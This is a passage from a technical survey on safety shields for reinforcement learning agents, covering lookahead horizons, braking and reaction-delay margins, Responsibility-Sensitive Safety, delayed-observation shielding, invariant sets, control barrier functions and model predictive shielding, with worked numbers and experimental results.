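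Gal, Shiller and Rimon (2009), in *Efficient and safe on-line motion planning in dynamic environments*, calculate a separate time limit for each obstacle instead of using one for all of them. Each limit is the shortest time in which the robot could avoid the obstacle by stopping or getting past it. They report that this makes the set of forbidden velocities match the inevitable collision states exactly at its boundary. *The Nonlinear Velocity Obstacle Revisited* claims only that the match is approximate and errs on the safe side. Both methods depend on knowing how the obstacles will move.

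A weaker safety requirement brings the horizon back to the stopping time $v/a$, even among moving obstacles. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) develops a controller with "passive safety", meaning the robot can always come to a full stop before anything touches it. If everything that moves follows the same rule, there are no collisions. A careless driver could still hit the robot, but the robot would be standing still. The required distance must also include the ground an obstacle can cover while the robot brakes, so the robot facing the 1 m/s cart needs 3 m.

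### Two pucks with different brakes

In an experiment that first appeared in 2021, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how inertia affects a learned blocker. Their paper, *Look Before You Leap*, aimed to extend human intervention to catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. Like HIRL, their method, MBHI, learns from a person's blocking decisions, but it uses a group of classifiers instead of one. It also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before an action takes effect, MBHI uses this model to simulate what would happen if the agent kept following its own policy for a set number of steps. If the classifiers find a catastrophe anywhere in the simulation, MBHI blocks the action and uses a planning method to choose a safer one.

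The researchers tested MBHI in two versions of PuckWorld, a simple simulation in which the agent steers a puck. The versions differed only in how quickly the puck could change its speed. The stopping times and distances below follow from the researchers' settings and are in the simulation's own units.

| | Sluggish puck | Nimble puck |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.002 | 0.025 |
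| Steps needed to stop | about 13 | 1 |
| Stopping distance | 0.156 | 0.0125 |
| MBHI's simulated steps | 10 | 1 |

HIRL, which does not look ahead, worked with the nimble puck but not with the sluggish one. MBHI nearly eliminated catastrophes with both. The stopping formula predicts these results. The nimble puck can stop within a step, but the sluggish puck at top speed needs more than twelve times the distance.

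The researchers chose the number of simulated steps for each task and tested the effect of varying it. *Look Before You Leap* acknowledges that the number must suit the task. MBHI does not work out its own horizon, so someone has to know roughly how long the system takes to stop, or find a good setting by trial.

A horizon of 10 steps worked for a puck that needs 13 to stop, partly because 10 steps cover about 96% of the stopping distance from top speed, as the formula for short horizons shows. It also worked because MBHI simulates the agent's own policy, and an agent heading for a catastrophe is often not braking. A sluggish puck that keeps its top speed covers its whole stopping distance in just over six steps, so a 10-step simulation reveals the danger in time. The blocker needs the full 13 steps only if the agent is already braking nearly as hard as it can.

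The experiment is good evidence that inertia can cause a blocker with no lookahead to fail. It tested only two accelerations, both in a simple simulation, so it cannot establish that the necessary horizon grows in direct proportion to $v/a$; the case for that comes from the physics.

### Testing the agent's policy or searching for any escape

The blocker in the previous section permitted an action if at least one way of continuing avoided harm. MBHI examines only the continuation that the agent's current policy would produce. Latent shielding, an earlier system described in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, does the same, simulating the learned policy up to 15 steps ahead.

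A longer horizon affects the two tests very differently. Suppose an agent that has not yet learned to brake is driving toward a wall at a steady 30 m/s, in a car that can brake at 6 m/s². The table gives the distance from the wall at which each kind of blocker would first intervene, assuming a perfect model and ignoring the length of a single step.

| Horizon | Searching for any escape | Simulating the agent's policy |
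|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 56 m | 75 m |
| 5 s | 75 m | 150 m |
| 10 s | 75 m | 300 m |
| 20 s | 75 m | 600 m |

The search improves until its horizon reaches the stopping time of 5 seconds, and at any longer horizon it still blocks at the correct distance of 75 m. The policy simulation happens to be right at 2.5 seconds. As its horizon grows beyond that, it blocks the agent farther from the wall, because it predicts the crash the agent would cause without intervention, even though the car still has plenty of room to brake. On a 300 m test track, a policy-simulation blocker with a 10-second horizon would never let this agent drive at 30 m/s.

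A policy simulation with a perfect model that looks at least $H^*+1$ steps ahead never permits a decisive action, because every continuation of such an action, including the agent's own, ends in harm within that time. Its only mistake is needlessly blocking safe actions, though it may block many.

Xu and colleagues point out that MBHI's decisions depend on the agent's policy, so it may allow an action at one stage of training and block the same action in the same state at another. If the agent learns to brake 80 m from the wall, the simulated car stops in time and MBHI does not intervene. But early in training, when the policy is poor, a long horizon can keep the agent away from places where it could learn to do better.

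Searching for any escape avoids this problem but relies more heavily on the model. Suppose the model overestimates the brakes by 10%, at 6.6 m/s² instead of 6. The search then finds an escape until the car is about 68 m from the wall, but the real car needs 75 m to stop. The blocker brakes too late, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Any search that needs only one successful continuation will accept one that succeeds only because of a model error. Simulating the agent that never brakes does not involve the brakes, so this error would not affect the result. Other model errors still affect a policy simulation, and they accumulate as it runs further ahead.

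### Inertia without motion

The same formulas apply to any quantity whose rate of change the controller can reduce only gradually. If the quantity is approaching a limit at a rate $r$, and the controller can reduce that rate by at most $c$ per unit of time, the quantity keeps moving for a time $r/c$ and covers a further $r^2/(2c)$. The blocker has to act while at least that much room remains before the limit.

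Blood glucose behaves somewhat like this in people with type 1 diabetes. Their bodies produce no insulin, which lowers blood glucose, so many of them wear a pump that delivers it. Glucose below 70 mg/dl is too low (hypoglycemia), and a severe episode can cause seizures or death. A pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove what it has already injected. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) cites a finding that insulin in the blood peaks about 60 minutes after an injection. A pump that switches off when glucose reaches 70 can therefore shorten the episode but not prevent it.

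To see how much warning an insulin pump might need, suppose glucose is falling by 1 mg/dl per minute when the pump stops, and the rate then decreases evenly to zero over 60 minutes. Glucose falls another 30 mg/dl in that time, so the pump has to stop by the time glucose reaches 100 mg/dl to keep it from going below 70. Real glucose doesn't follow this curve exactly, and it also changes with meals and exercise, so researchers have had to find a good horizon by experiment.

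Bruce Buckingham's research group tried several horizons. In its first clinic study, the insulin pump stopped if an algorithm predicted glucose below 80 mg/dl within 30 minutes, and this prevented 56% of episodes of hypoglycemia. A later version combined five algorithms, predicted glucose 35 minutes ahead and prevented hypoglycemia on about 75% of nights. The group then extended the horizon to 70 minutes, partly to stop the insulin earlier. In the clinic, this prevented hypoglycemia in 11 of 15 people, but glucose afterward rose above 180 mg/dl, the top of the safe range, in 13 of the 15. The researchers had deliberately caused the low glucose by giving extra insulin and had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the rise was due to the pump.

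Two trials at home did have comparison nights.

| Horizon | Nights with hypoglycemia, with and without the system | Mean morning glucose, with and without the system |
|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 19% and 26% | 158 and 125 mg/dl |
| 30 minutes | 16% and 30% | 144 and 133 mg/dl |

The shorter horizon did better on both measures. But the researchers had also changed other rules, such as restarting the insulin as soon as glucose began to rise, so the trials do not isolate the effect of the horizon. Vettoretti and Facchinetti agree that a longer horizon would ideally compensate for insulin's delayed action, but they say that looking too far ahead in practice produces more false alarms, each of which withholds insulin the person needs. The MiniMed 640G, a commercial pump described in *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, looks 30 minutes ahead, half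 the time injected insulin takes to peak.

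## How much does the blocker's own reaction delay add?

The stopping distances so far are for brakes that work the instant the blocker calls for them. In practice, a sensor has to detect the danger, a computer or a person has to decide what to do, and the correction has to reach the machine and take effect. The blocker's reaction latency is the time from when a danger becomes observable to when the correction takes effect, and the system keeps moving during that time.

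*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) calls the three parts observation delay, inference delay and execution delay, and cites a finding that only their total matters for choosing actions. A car with a camera that lags by 0.3 seconds and instant brakes has the same problem as one with an instant camera and brakes that take 0.3 seconds to grip. Engineers still need to know each delay separately, because a faster camera doesn't make the brakes grip sooner. A blocker that checks at fixed intervals also adds a delay of up to one interval, which is longest when a danger appears just after a check.

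If a car holds its speed $v$ during a latency of $\tau$ seconds, it covers $v\tau$ before it begins to brake. With braking of $a$, the stopping margin becomes

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 33 m to stop with no delay and 53 m with a one-second delay. The delay raises the time the blocker has to look ahead from 3.3 to 4.3 seconds, or from about 33 steps of 0.1 seconds to 43.

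The delay accounts for a larger share of the margin at low speeds, because the distance covered during the delay grows with $v$ while the braking distance grows with $v^2$. With these brakes and a one-second delay, the two distances are equal at 12 m/s. At 5 m/s the car covers 5 m before it starts to brake and about 2 m while braking, so better brakes could save at most about 2 m.

### When the agent speeds up during the delay

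The term $v\tau$ is too small if the agent can accelerate while the blocker is reacting. A learning agent may well accelerate then, since the blocker is reacting to something dangerous the agent is doing.

The standard treatment of this case comes from three researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One of the rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time and only then starts to brake. If the rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe distance is

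$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\tau + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\tau)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right).$$

Here $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration, $b_{\text{rear}}$ is the least braking it will apply after responding, and $b_{\text{front}}$ is the most braking the front car will apply. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels during the delay. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by the end of the delay. The last is the distance the front car travels before it stops, which the rear car can also use.

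For a wall, $v_f$ is zero and the last term disappears. The table compares the two margins for a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s².

| Delay | Margin at constant speed | Margin if the agent accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 33 m | 33 m |
| 0.1 s | 35 m | 36 m |
| 0.5 s | 43 m | 49 m |
| 1 s | 53 m | 66 m |
| 2 s | 73 m | 102 m |

With a delay of one second, acceleration adds 12 m to the margin. Only 1.5 m of this is extra distance travelled during that second. The rest comes from having to brake from 23 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

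Suppose the agent accelerates for the full second. If the blocker ignores its own delay and calls for the brakes 33 m from the wall, the car hits the wall at nearly 20 m/s, about as fast as it was going when the blocker called for them. If the blocker allows for the delay but not the acceleration, it calls for the brakes at 53 m and the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s. To prevent the crash, the blocker must allow for both and call for the brakes at 66 m.

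Allowing for the worst case during the delay also makes the rule possible to follow. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS rules, explains that the rear car's behavior during the response time is arbitrary, and that no real car could carry out the strategy without a response time. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove that a rear car that follows the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. Before any collision, the distance must first fall to the minimum, and at that moment the rear car has exactly enough room for its delay, acceleration and braking.

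The guarantee holds only if the values in the formula are right. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 41 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car needs 66 m, the same as for a wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that treating every car ahead as stationary would make normal traffic impossible, and argue that regulators should set the values. For two cars driving toward each other, the rule assumes both may accelerate during the response time. With the figures above, each car needs 66 m, about 131 m in all, compared with 67 m if both could respond instantly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) develops formal safety proofs for both the same-direction and head-on cases.

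A car at top speed cannot accelerate, so the simpler formula is exact at that speed. Stopping also takes longest from top speed, so acceleration increases the margin the blocker must keep at every lower speed without lengthening the longest horizon it needs.

### When a person is too slow to be the blocker

Most of a human overseer's delay is time spent deciding. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the overseer took 0.8 seconds on average to process one observation, and they put the lower limit for any human at 0.1 seconds. The average measures how long labeling took, and a person might react faster or slower to a sudden danger, but it gives a rough scale. For the car at 20 m/s, a delay of 0.8 seconds raises the margin from 33 m to 59 m if the agent may accelerate.

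On a clear road this is manageable, because the wall is visible from much farther away. But a person cannot be the blocker when the danger becomes recognizable too late for them to react and make the correction. If a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead of this car, a blocker that reacts within 0.1 seconds can stop the car in time, but a person who takes 0.8 seconds cannot.

HIRL's overseer had to judge every action just before it took effect. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and the agent in Space Invaders chose a new action every fourth frame, or every 0.067 seconds at normal speed, which is shorter than the lower limit of human reaction time. To give an overseer 0.8 seconds per choice, the researchers would have had to run the game at about one-twelfth of normal speed.

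A game can be slowed down, but real traffic cannot. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme, HIRL, cannot be used for real-world tasks that are inherently fast. They added that many computer tasks can be slowed, but that doing so may make the agent learn too slowly. HIRL needed the slower speed only until its classifier took over.

The time per observation also determines how much work it takes to train such a classifier. The Pong overseer labeled 120 catastrophic actions and saw about 166 observations for each one, which took roughly four hours at 0.8 seconds per observation. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 involved one. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days of continuous watching, or two weeks at the human limit of 0.1 seconds per observation.

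### Building a shield that works from old observations

The RSS formula handles delay only when one car follows another along a lane. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built blockers that allow for delay in any system with a finite number of states. With a delay of $\delta$ steps, their blocker receives only the state from $\delta$ steps ago, and it keeps a list of the actions it has passed on since then. Many current states may fit that information, because other people and vehicles have also been moving. The blocker has to choose an action that is safe in all of them.

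The construction uses an algorithm by Martin Fränzle and his co-authors. It starts from the case with no delay and calculates backward from the unsafe states to find, for each state, the actions that are safe whatever the environment does.

With a delay of one step, the blocker works from the previous state and the action it passed on there. The algorithm lists every state the environment could have produced since, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If no action qualifies, the algorithm goes back and forbids the previous action. This may leave an earlier situation without a permitted action, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes.

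The algorithm then uses the table for a one-step delay to compute the table for a two-step delay, and so on up to the longest delay the designers expect. If the agent cannot keep a state safe under a short delay, it cannot do so under a longer one, so the algorithm can drop that state before moving on to longer delays.

The repeated check is necessary because every state the system might currently be in can be safe even when no single action is safe in all of them. Suppose a robot enters a one-way tunnel that takes 50 steps to walk through. At the far end, a cart comes toward it in either the left or the right lane, and the robot has one step to move into the other lane. With an up-to-date view, the blocker can detect the cart and pick the free lane, so it never needs to look more than a step ahead. If its view is one step old, it has to pick a lane before it receives the cart's position,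 and either choice may be fatal. The blocker must therefore keep the robot out of the tunnel, which means a one-step delay has moved the decisive action back by about 50 steps.

The problem here comes from uncertainty about the cart. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, points out that if the environment has only one possible move in each state, a blocker that remembers its own actions can work out exactly where the system is now. Every safe state then remains safe under any delay. One example is a car approaching a wall that has been in view all along. The blocker has to order braking earlier, but the car starts to brake at the same spot as it would without the delay. The blocker also doesn't have to assume that the agent accelerates, because it knows which actions it has approved.

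When the blocker rejects an action, it often has several safe ones to choose from. Cano Córdoba and his co-authors tried two ways of choosing. One favors states that stay safe under the longest delays, and the other favors states the most steps from an unsafe state. Because the current state is uncertain, the blocker averages the score over all the possible states. The two methods picked the same action in most states, and the second takes less computation.

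### What the delay cost in experiments

The researchers first tested their blockers in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a driving program they had modified to be reckless. In one scenario, the agent's car and another car approached a crossing with no traffic lights or signs. The blocker worked in steps of 0.5 seconds and received information about the other car up to three steps late. It had to prevent a collision no matter how the other car braked or accelerated. To be safe, the model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking.

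The blockers prevented a collision in every run, across a range of starting positions and speeds. With no delay, the blocker braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it started braking earlier and switched on and off several times, because it kept preparing for a worst case that did not happen.

In a second scenario, pedestrians at a crosswalk could move up to 1 m in any direction per step. A pedestrian could move closer to the car during the delay, so the blocker braked sooner when the delay was longer. Occasionally the car reached a state where the blocker had no permitted action, which the researchers attributed to rounding positions and speeds to a grid. No run broke the safety rule, but the safety proof did not cover those states.

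A simpler test in a grid world measured the effect on the agent's performance. A robot collected treasures while a child chased it, and the blocker had to keep them from colliding. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps. One blocker gave the robot the allowed actions in advance, and the other replaced unsafe actions after the robot chose them.

| Delay (steps) | Treasures, allowed actions listed | Interventions | Treasures, unsafe actions replaced | Interventions |
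|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 117.4 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 150.4 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 160.1 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 182.2 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

When the delay was three steps, the robot collected about 40% fewer treasures with either blocker. The first step of delay reduced the number collected more than the next two combined. These figures measure the treasures lost by allowing for delay. The benefit of allowing for it is still theoretical, because we do not know how many collisions an ordinary blocker would have caused with the same old observations.

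Computing the blocker also took longer as the delay grew. For the crossing, the time rose from 1.5 seconds with no delay to 13, 48 and 167 seconds with delays of one, two and three steps. This computation finishes before the car sets off, so it does not slow the blocker's reactions, but it does limit how much delay a designer can allow for. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) describes a more direct method, which treats the queue of recent actions as part of the state. With three actions and a delay of ten steps, each original state has 59,049 possible queues. The step-by-step algorithm is more practical, but no method is likely to be fast in every case. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) proves that deciding whether safety is possible under a given delay is PSPACE-hard, and such problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones.

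Cano Córdoba does not consider the method ready for use on real roads. The method needs a model without probabilities, and it makes the agent very cautious, even more so when there is a delay. If the real world departs from the model, the blocker's behavior is undefined.

*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) later extended the theory to timed games, in which the exact timing of an action matters, not just its order. When delays vary, observations can arrive out of order. If the agent has to use them in order, as in the 2025 work on random delays, one late observation holds up all the ones behind it. Cano Córdoba and his co-authors handle varying delays by planning for the longest one. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), recommends giving the agent information about the delay and also adding a blocker, which it calls an effective practical compromise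 for systems with several agents.

### When looking further ahead makes the blocker slower

Some blockers search through possible futures while the agent is running, instead of looking up an answer computed in advance. Their computing time is part of the latency. A longer horizon takes longer to search, and the added delay requires an even longer one.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem and do not come from any real system. Suppose a blocker works in steps of 0.1 seconds, and each extra step of lookahead doubles the number of action sequences it has to examine, so that a search of $H$ steps takes $0.001 \times 2^H$ seconds. The horizon has to cover both the computing time and the time the system needs to stop:

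$$0.1H \geq t_{\text{stop}} + 0.001 \times 2^H.$$

| Horizon (steps) | Time covered | Computing time | Longest stopping time it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.016 s | 0.384 s |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 0.064 s | 0.536 s |
| 7 | 0.7 s | 0.128 s | 0.572 s |
| 8 | 0.8 s | 0.256 s | 0.544 s |
| 9 | 0.9 s | 0.512 s | 0.388 s |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 1.024 s | none |

Looking further ahead helps up to seven steps. The eighth step covers another 0.1 seconds but takes 0.128 seconds to compute, so it leaves less time to stop. At ten steps, the search takes longer than the period it covers. No horizon is long enough for an agent that needs more than about 0.57 seconds to stop. With braking of 6 m/s², this blocker could protect a vehicle moving at up to 3.4 m/s, roughly the speed of a jogger. If sensing and acting took another 0.2 seconds, the limit would fall to 2.2 m/s.

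A faster computer raises the limit only slowly. One ten times as fast can handle a stopping time of 0.90 seconds, and one a thousand times as fast can handle 1.57 seconds. Starting a new search at every step, with several running at once, doesn't help. The blocker then gets an answer every 0.1 seconds, but each answer is still based on an observation made when its search began.

The trap depends on computation time doubling with each added step. If the blocker examined only one sequence of actions, such as full braking, and each step took 0.001 seconds to simulate, looking 100 steps, or 10 seconds, ahead would take 0.1 seconds. But the blocker would miss any other escape, such as swerving.

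### Harms that grow in proportion to themselves

For the car, latency adds a distance to the margin. If a harm grows in proportion to its own size, latency multiplies the margin instead. A quantity that doubles every $T$ seconds grows during a delay of $\tau$ seconds by a factor of

$$2^{\tau/T}.$$

Suppose bacteria in a tank double every 20 minutes, the limit is one million per milliliter, and a disinfectant stops all growth once it takes effect. If it takes 140 minutes from the moment a sample is due until the disinfectant works, the count doubles seven times during the delay, growing by a factor of 128. The blocker therefore has to act when the count is about 7,800, less than 1% of the limit. Halving the delay would let it wait until the count reached about 88,000.

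The blocker's reaction delay extends the lookahead horizon only by the length of the delay, as it does for a car. The hard part is recognizing the danger while it is still small. If the sensor cannot detect bacteria below 5% of the limit, the delay can be at most 4.3 doublings, or 86 minutes, however far ahead the blocker looks.

Small errors in the delay also matter much more when harm grows by doubling than when it grows at a constant rate. If the blocker for a car moving at constant speed takes 1.1 seconds to react instead of 1, it needs another 2 m. If the disinfectant takes 10% longer than expected, the bacteria double 7.7 times instead of 7 and overshoot the limit by about 60%.

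When new disturbances keep arriving, a delay can even make control impossible. In the doubling system described earlier, $x' = 2x + u$, the agent can push $x$ up or down by at most 1 per step. Suppose an unpredictable push of up to 0.01 also arrives at every step, and the blocker learns of each push five steps late. By then the push has grown to as much as 0.32, and it doubles to 0.64 as the correction takes effect. The agent can make a correction that large, so it can still keep $x$ under control forever.

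With a delay of six steps, the push has grown to 0.64 by the time the blocker detects it. It then doubles to 1.28, the strongest correction removes 1, and the next late push adds 0.64, bringing the total to 0.92. One step later the total is 1.48, and from there $x$ grows faster than the agent can reduce it. A run of pushes in the wrong direction will make this blocker fail from any starting point. Keeping a car farther from the wall can make up for a slower blocker, but no margin is wide enough here.

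## Can a permanently safe set replace a long lookahead?

By the stopping formulas, a car at 30 m/s with brakes of 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds needs a blocker that looks 51 steps ahead. A blocker that already has the formula for stopping distance can make the same decisions by looking one step ahead. Let $d'$ be the distance to the wall after the proposed action and $v'$ the speed. The blocker permits the action only if

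$$d' \geq \frac{v'^2}{2a},$$

so the car's position plus its stopping distance always stays short of the wall.

Suppose the car is 80 m from the wall, 5 m more than it needs to stop, and the agent tries to accelerate at 3 m/s². After one step the car would be 77.0 m away and would need 76.5 m to stop, so the blocker allows the acceleration. At the next step, even holding that speed would leave the car 74.0 m away and still needing 76.5 m. The blocker therefore applies full braking, which cuts the stopping distance to 73.5 m. The car has about half a meter to spare both before and after the braking step.

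In a step of length $\Delta$, full braking brings the car closer to the wall by $v\Delta - a\Delta^2/2$ and shortens the stopping distance by the same amount. The spare distance therefore never shrinks while the car brakes fully, so a car that passes the test once can always pass it again by braking.

An invariant set contains only safe states, and from each of them some available action keeps the system in the set. For the car, the set consists of every combination of distance and speed that leaves enough room to stop. The blocker doesn't have to simulate the next 50 steps while the car is moving, because the formula that defines the set already accounts for them.

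### Small sets and the largest one

A system usually has many invariant sets. A car parked before the wall can stay parked, so the parked states form an invariant set. A blocker that allowed only those states would never let the car move. Another invariant set contains the states from which the car could stop before the wall using half its braking power. A blocker using this set also keeps the car safe, but makes it start braking about 150 m from the wall instead of 75 m.

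The largest invariant set, called the viability kernel, contains every safe state. Staying inside any invariant set prevents the catastrophe, but only the viability kernel allows every safe action. The viability kernel consists of the states that the backward calculation from the unsafe states has not reached when it ends.

The viability kernel can exist even when there is no longest doomed time $H^*$. In the doubling system, $x' = 2x + u$, no finite lookahead detects every doomed state, but the viability kernel is the range from −1 to 1. A blocker that has this range only needs to check whether the next $x$ falls inside it.

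In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) extend the idea to harm that builds up, where the agent must keep its total damage within a budget. For every state, they estimate the least total damage that any policy could do from there on. The permitted set for a given budget contains the states where this minimum is within the budget. Ignoring the discounting of future damage, an agent with 10 units left may take an action that does 4 units of damage only if the minimum from the next state is at most 6. As with the car, every state in the set has at least one permitted action. They warn that tracking the exact remaining budget in this way works only if outcomes are not random.

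### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often describe an invariant set by a formula called a control barrier function. In the version that Tan and colleagues use, the function $h$ has to be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $h(x)$ is zero or more, some action must lead to a next state $x'$ with

$$h(x') \geq (1-\alpha)\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. The states where $h$ is not negative then form an invariant set. For the car, $h$ can be the spare distance, $d - v^2/(2a)$.

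A blocker can test actions with the same inequality, and $\alpha$ then controls how gradually it intervenes. A car that holds 30 m/s uses up 3 m of spare distance per step. With $\alpha = 1$, the car may use all its spare distance in one step, so the blocker first intervenes about 78 m from the wall. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the car may use only a tenth of its spare distance in any step, so the blocker starts slowing it earlier, about 105 m from the wall, but more gently.

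For most systems, nobody has a formula like the car's. Tan and colleagues tried to learn one from the task described earlier, which gives a reward of 1 for every step without harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe state has a value of 100 and a doomed state has a lower value, so a threshold on the learned value, which they set at 50, can separate the two. A state's value is below 50 if harm is certain within 68 steps, but above 50 if the agent can delay harm for longer. The threshold therefore implies a horizon, as the researchers point out. Their blocker looks only one step ahead when running, but it is reliable only if $H^*$ is at most 68.

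The researchers tested the method on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With an ordinary neural network, the agent kept the pole up for an average of 493 steps out of 500, yet the learned function met the two conditions for a barrier at only 48% of the sampled states. Restricting the network's output to the range of possible values raised this to 75%, but the share of states classed as safe fell from 77% to 48%. Good performance at the task is thus poor evidence that an agent has learned a valid barrier. The conditions must hold everywhere in the set, because a single exception invalidates the proof that the system stays inside.

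### Looking ahead to a safe ending

An engineer who cannot find a large invariant set may still find a small one, such as the parked car, and lookahead can make up for its small size. The blocker examines the next $H$ steps and permits an action only if some continuation avoids harm throughout those steps and ends inside the invariant set. The requirement to end inside the set is called the end condition.

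The simplest way to check it is to try one fixed rule, called a backup policy, instead of searching through many sequences of actions. For a car the rule might be full braking. Osbert Bastani proposed a blocker of this kind, model predictive shielding, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). At each step, the blocker does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the agent's proposed action would lead to.
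2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated run avoids harm and reaches the invariant set, it lets the agent's action through.
4. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's action to the real system.

Bastani assumes nothing about the agent's policy, which can be any neural network. Li and Bastani split the backup policy into a part that brings the system to a resting point and a part that holds it there (*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, 2019).

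The guarantee lasts forever because each step leaves the blocker with a working plan for the next. Suppose the system starts in the invariant set, where the backup policy can keep it. If the agent's action passes the check, the check has produced a new plan that starts from the next state and ends in the invariant set. If the action fails, the blocker takes one step of the plan it already had, and the rest of that plan still works. Even if every later action fails, the blocker can follow the old plan into the invariant set and stay there without having to find a new one.

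A predictive safety filter uses the same argument but searches for a suitable sequence of actions, usually one whose first action is as close as possible to what the agent proposed. After each step, the blocker can make a new plan of the same length by dropping the action just taken and adding one at the end that keeps the system in the invariant set. It can use this plan if a new search finds nothing better.

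A reserve plan also helps when computation is slow. A blocker that relies on a fresh search may have no verified action to take if the search runs late. With a verified plan, it can take that plan's next step, so slow computation makes it override the agent more often but does not make it unsafe. It must still predict what state the system will be in when the computation finishes, and check the proposed action from that state.

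### More freedom, not more safety

In the doubling system, a longer horizon makes the blocker accept more states with the end condition and fewer without it. Suppose the engineer knows only that $x$ can stay at 0 and uses that single state as the invariant set. The agent can reach 0 within $H$ steps if $x$ is at most $1 - 1/2^H$ from zero, so the blocker accepts those states. Plain lookahead accepts every state within $1 + 9/2^H$ of zero.

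| Steps examined | Plain lookahead accepts $x$ up to | Lookahead that must end at 0 accepts $x$ up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 1.281 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 1.009 | 0.999 |

The true limit is 1. Plain lookahead approaches it from above, so it accepts some doomed states at every horizon. With the end condition, the blocker approaches the limit from below, so it rejects some safe states but never accepts a doomed one, even with a horizon of one step. If the engineer uses the whole range from −1 to 1 as the invariant set, the blocker makes neither mistake at any horizon.

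The same thing happens with the car. Suppose its top speed is 30 m/s and the invariant set contains only the parked states. The blocker's lookahead must then cover one step for the agent's action plus the steps needed to brake to a stop.

| Horizon (steps) | Plain lookahead: speed at which the car can hit the wall | With the end condition: highest speed the blocker allows |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 m/s | 6 m/s |
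| 26 | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 51 | no crash | 30 m/s |
| 101 | no crash | 30 m/s |

With the end condition, a horizon that is too short makes the car drive slowly rather than crash. Extending the horizon beyond the full stopping time has no further effect. A designer who is unsure about $H^*$ can therefore start with a short horizon and lengthen it until the agent performs well enough. With plain lookahead, the designer would have to find out from accidents whether the horizon was long enough.

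### Recovery-based shielding with a learned model

Model predictive shielding needs an accurate model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a version that learns the model while the agent trains. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. The blocker uses it to predict a region that should contain the next state, then a region for each later step under the backup policy, up to $N$ steps. It permits the agent's action only if every region is free of harm and the last lies entirely inside the invariant set. Each check has a small chance of error, and these chances add up over a run.

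Goodall and Belardinelli's proof does not depend on the choice of $N$. A smaller $N$ gives the backup policy less time to return to the invariant set, so the blocker rejects more actions. Increasing $N$ adds computation time, and beyond a certain point it makes no other significant difference. In one of their timing comparisons on CartPole, choosing actions took 0.75 seconds with $N = 5$ and 6.5 seconds with $N = 100$.

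The blocker was tested on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. For five of these tasks, the table compares it with two methods that have no blocker, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian. Both train the agent to keep violations low on average. Each entry gives the agent's reward at the end of training, followed by its probability of staying safe.

| Task | Recovery-based shielding | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
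|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88% |
| Get past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 94% | 34.2, 0% |
| Drive on a road with a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

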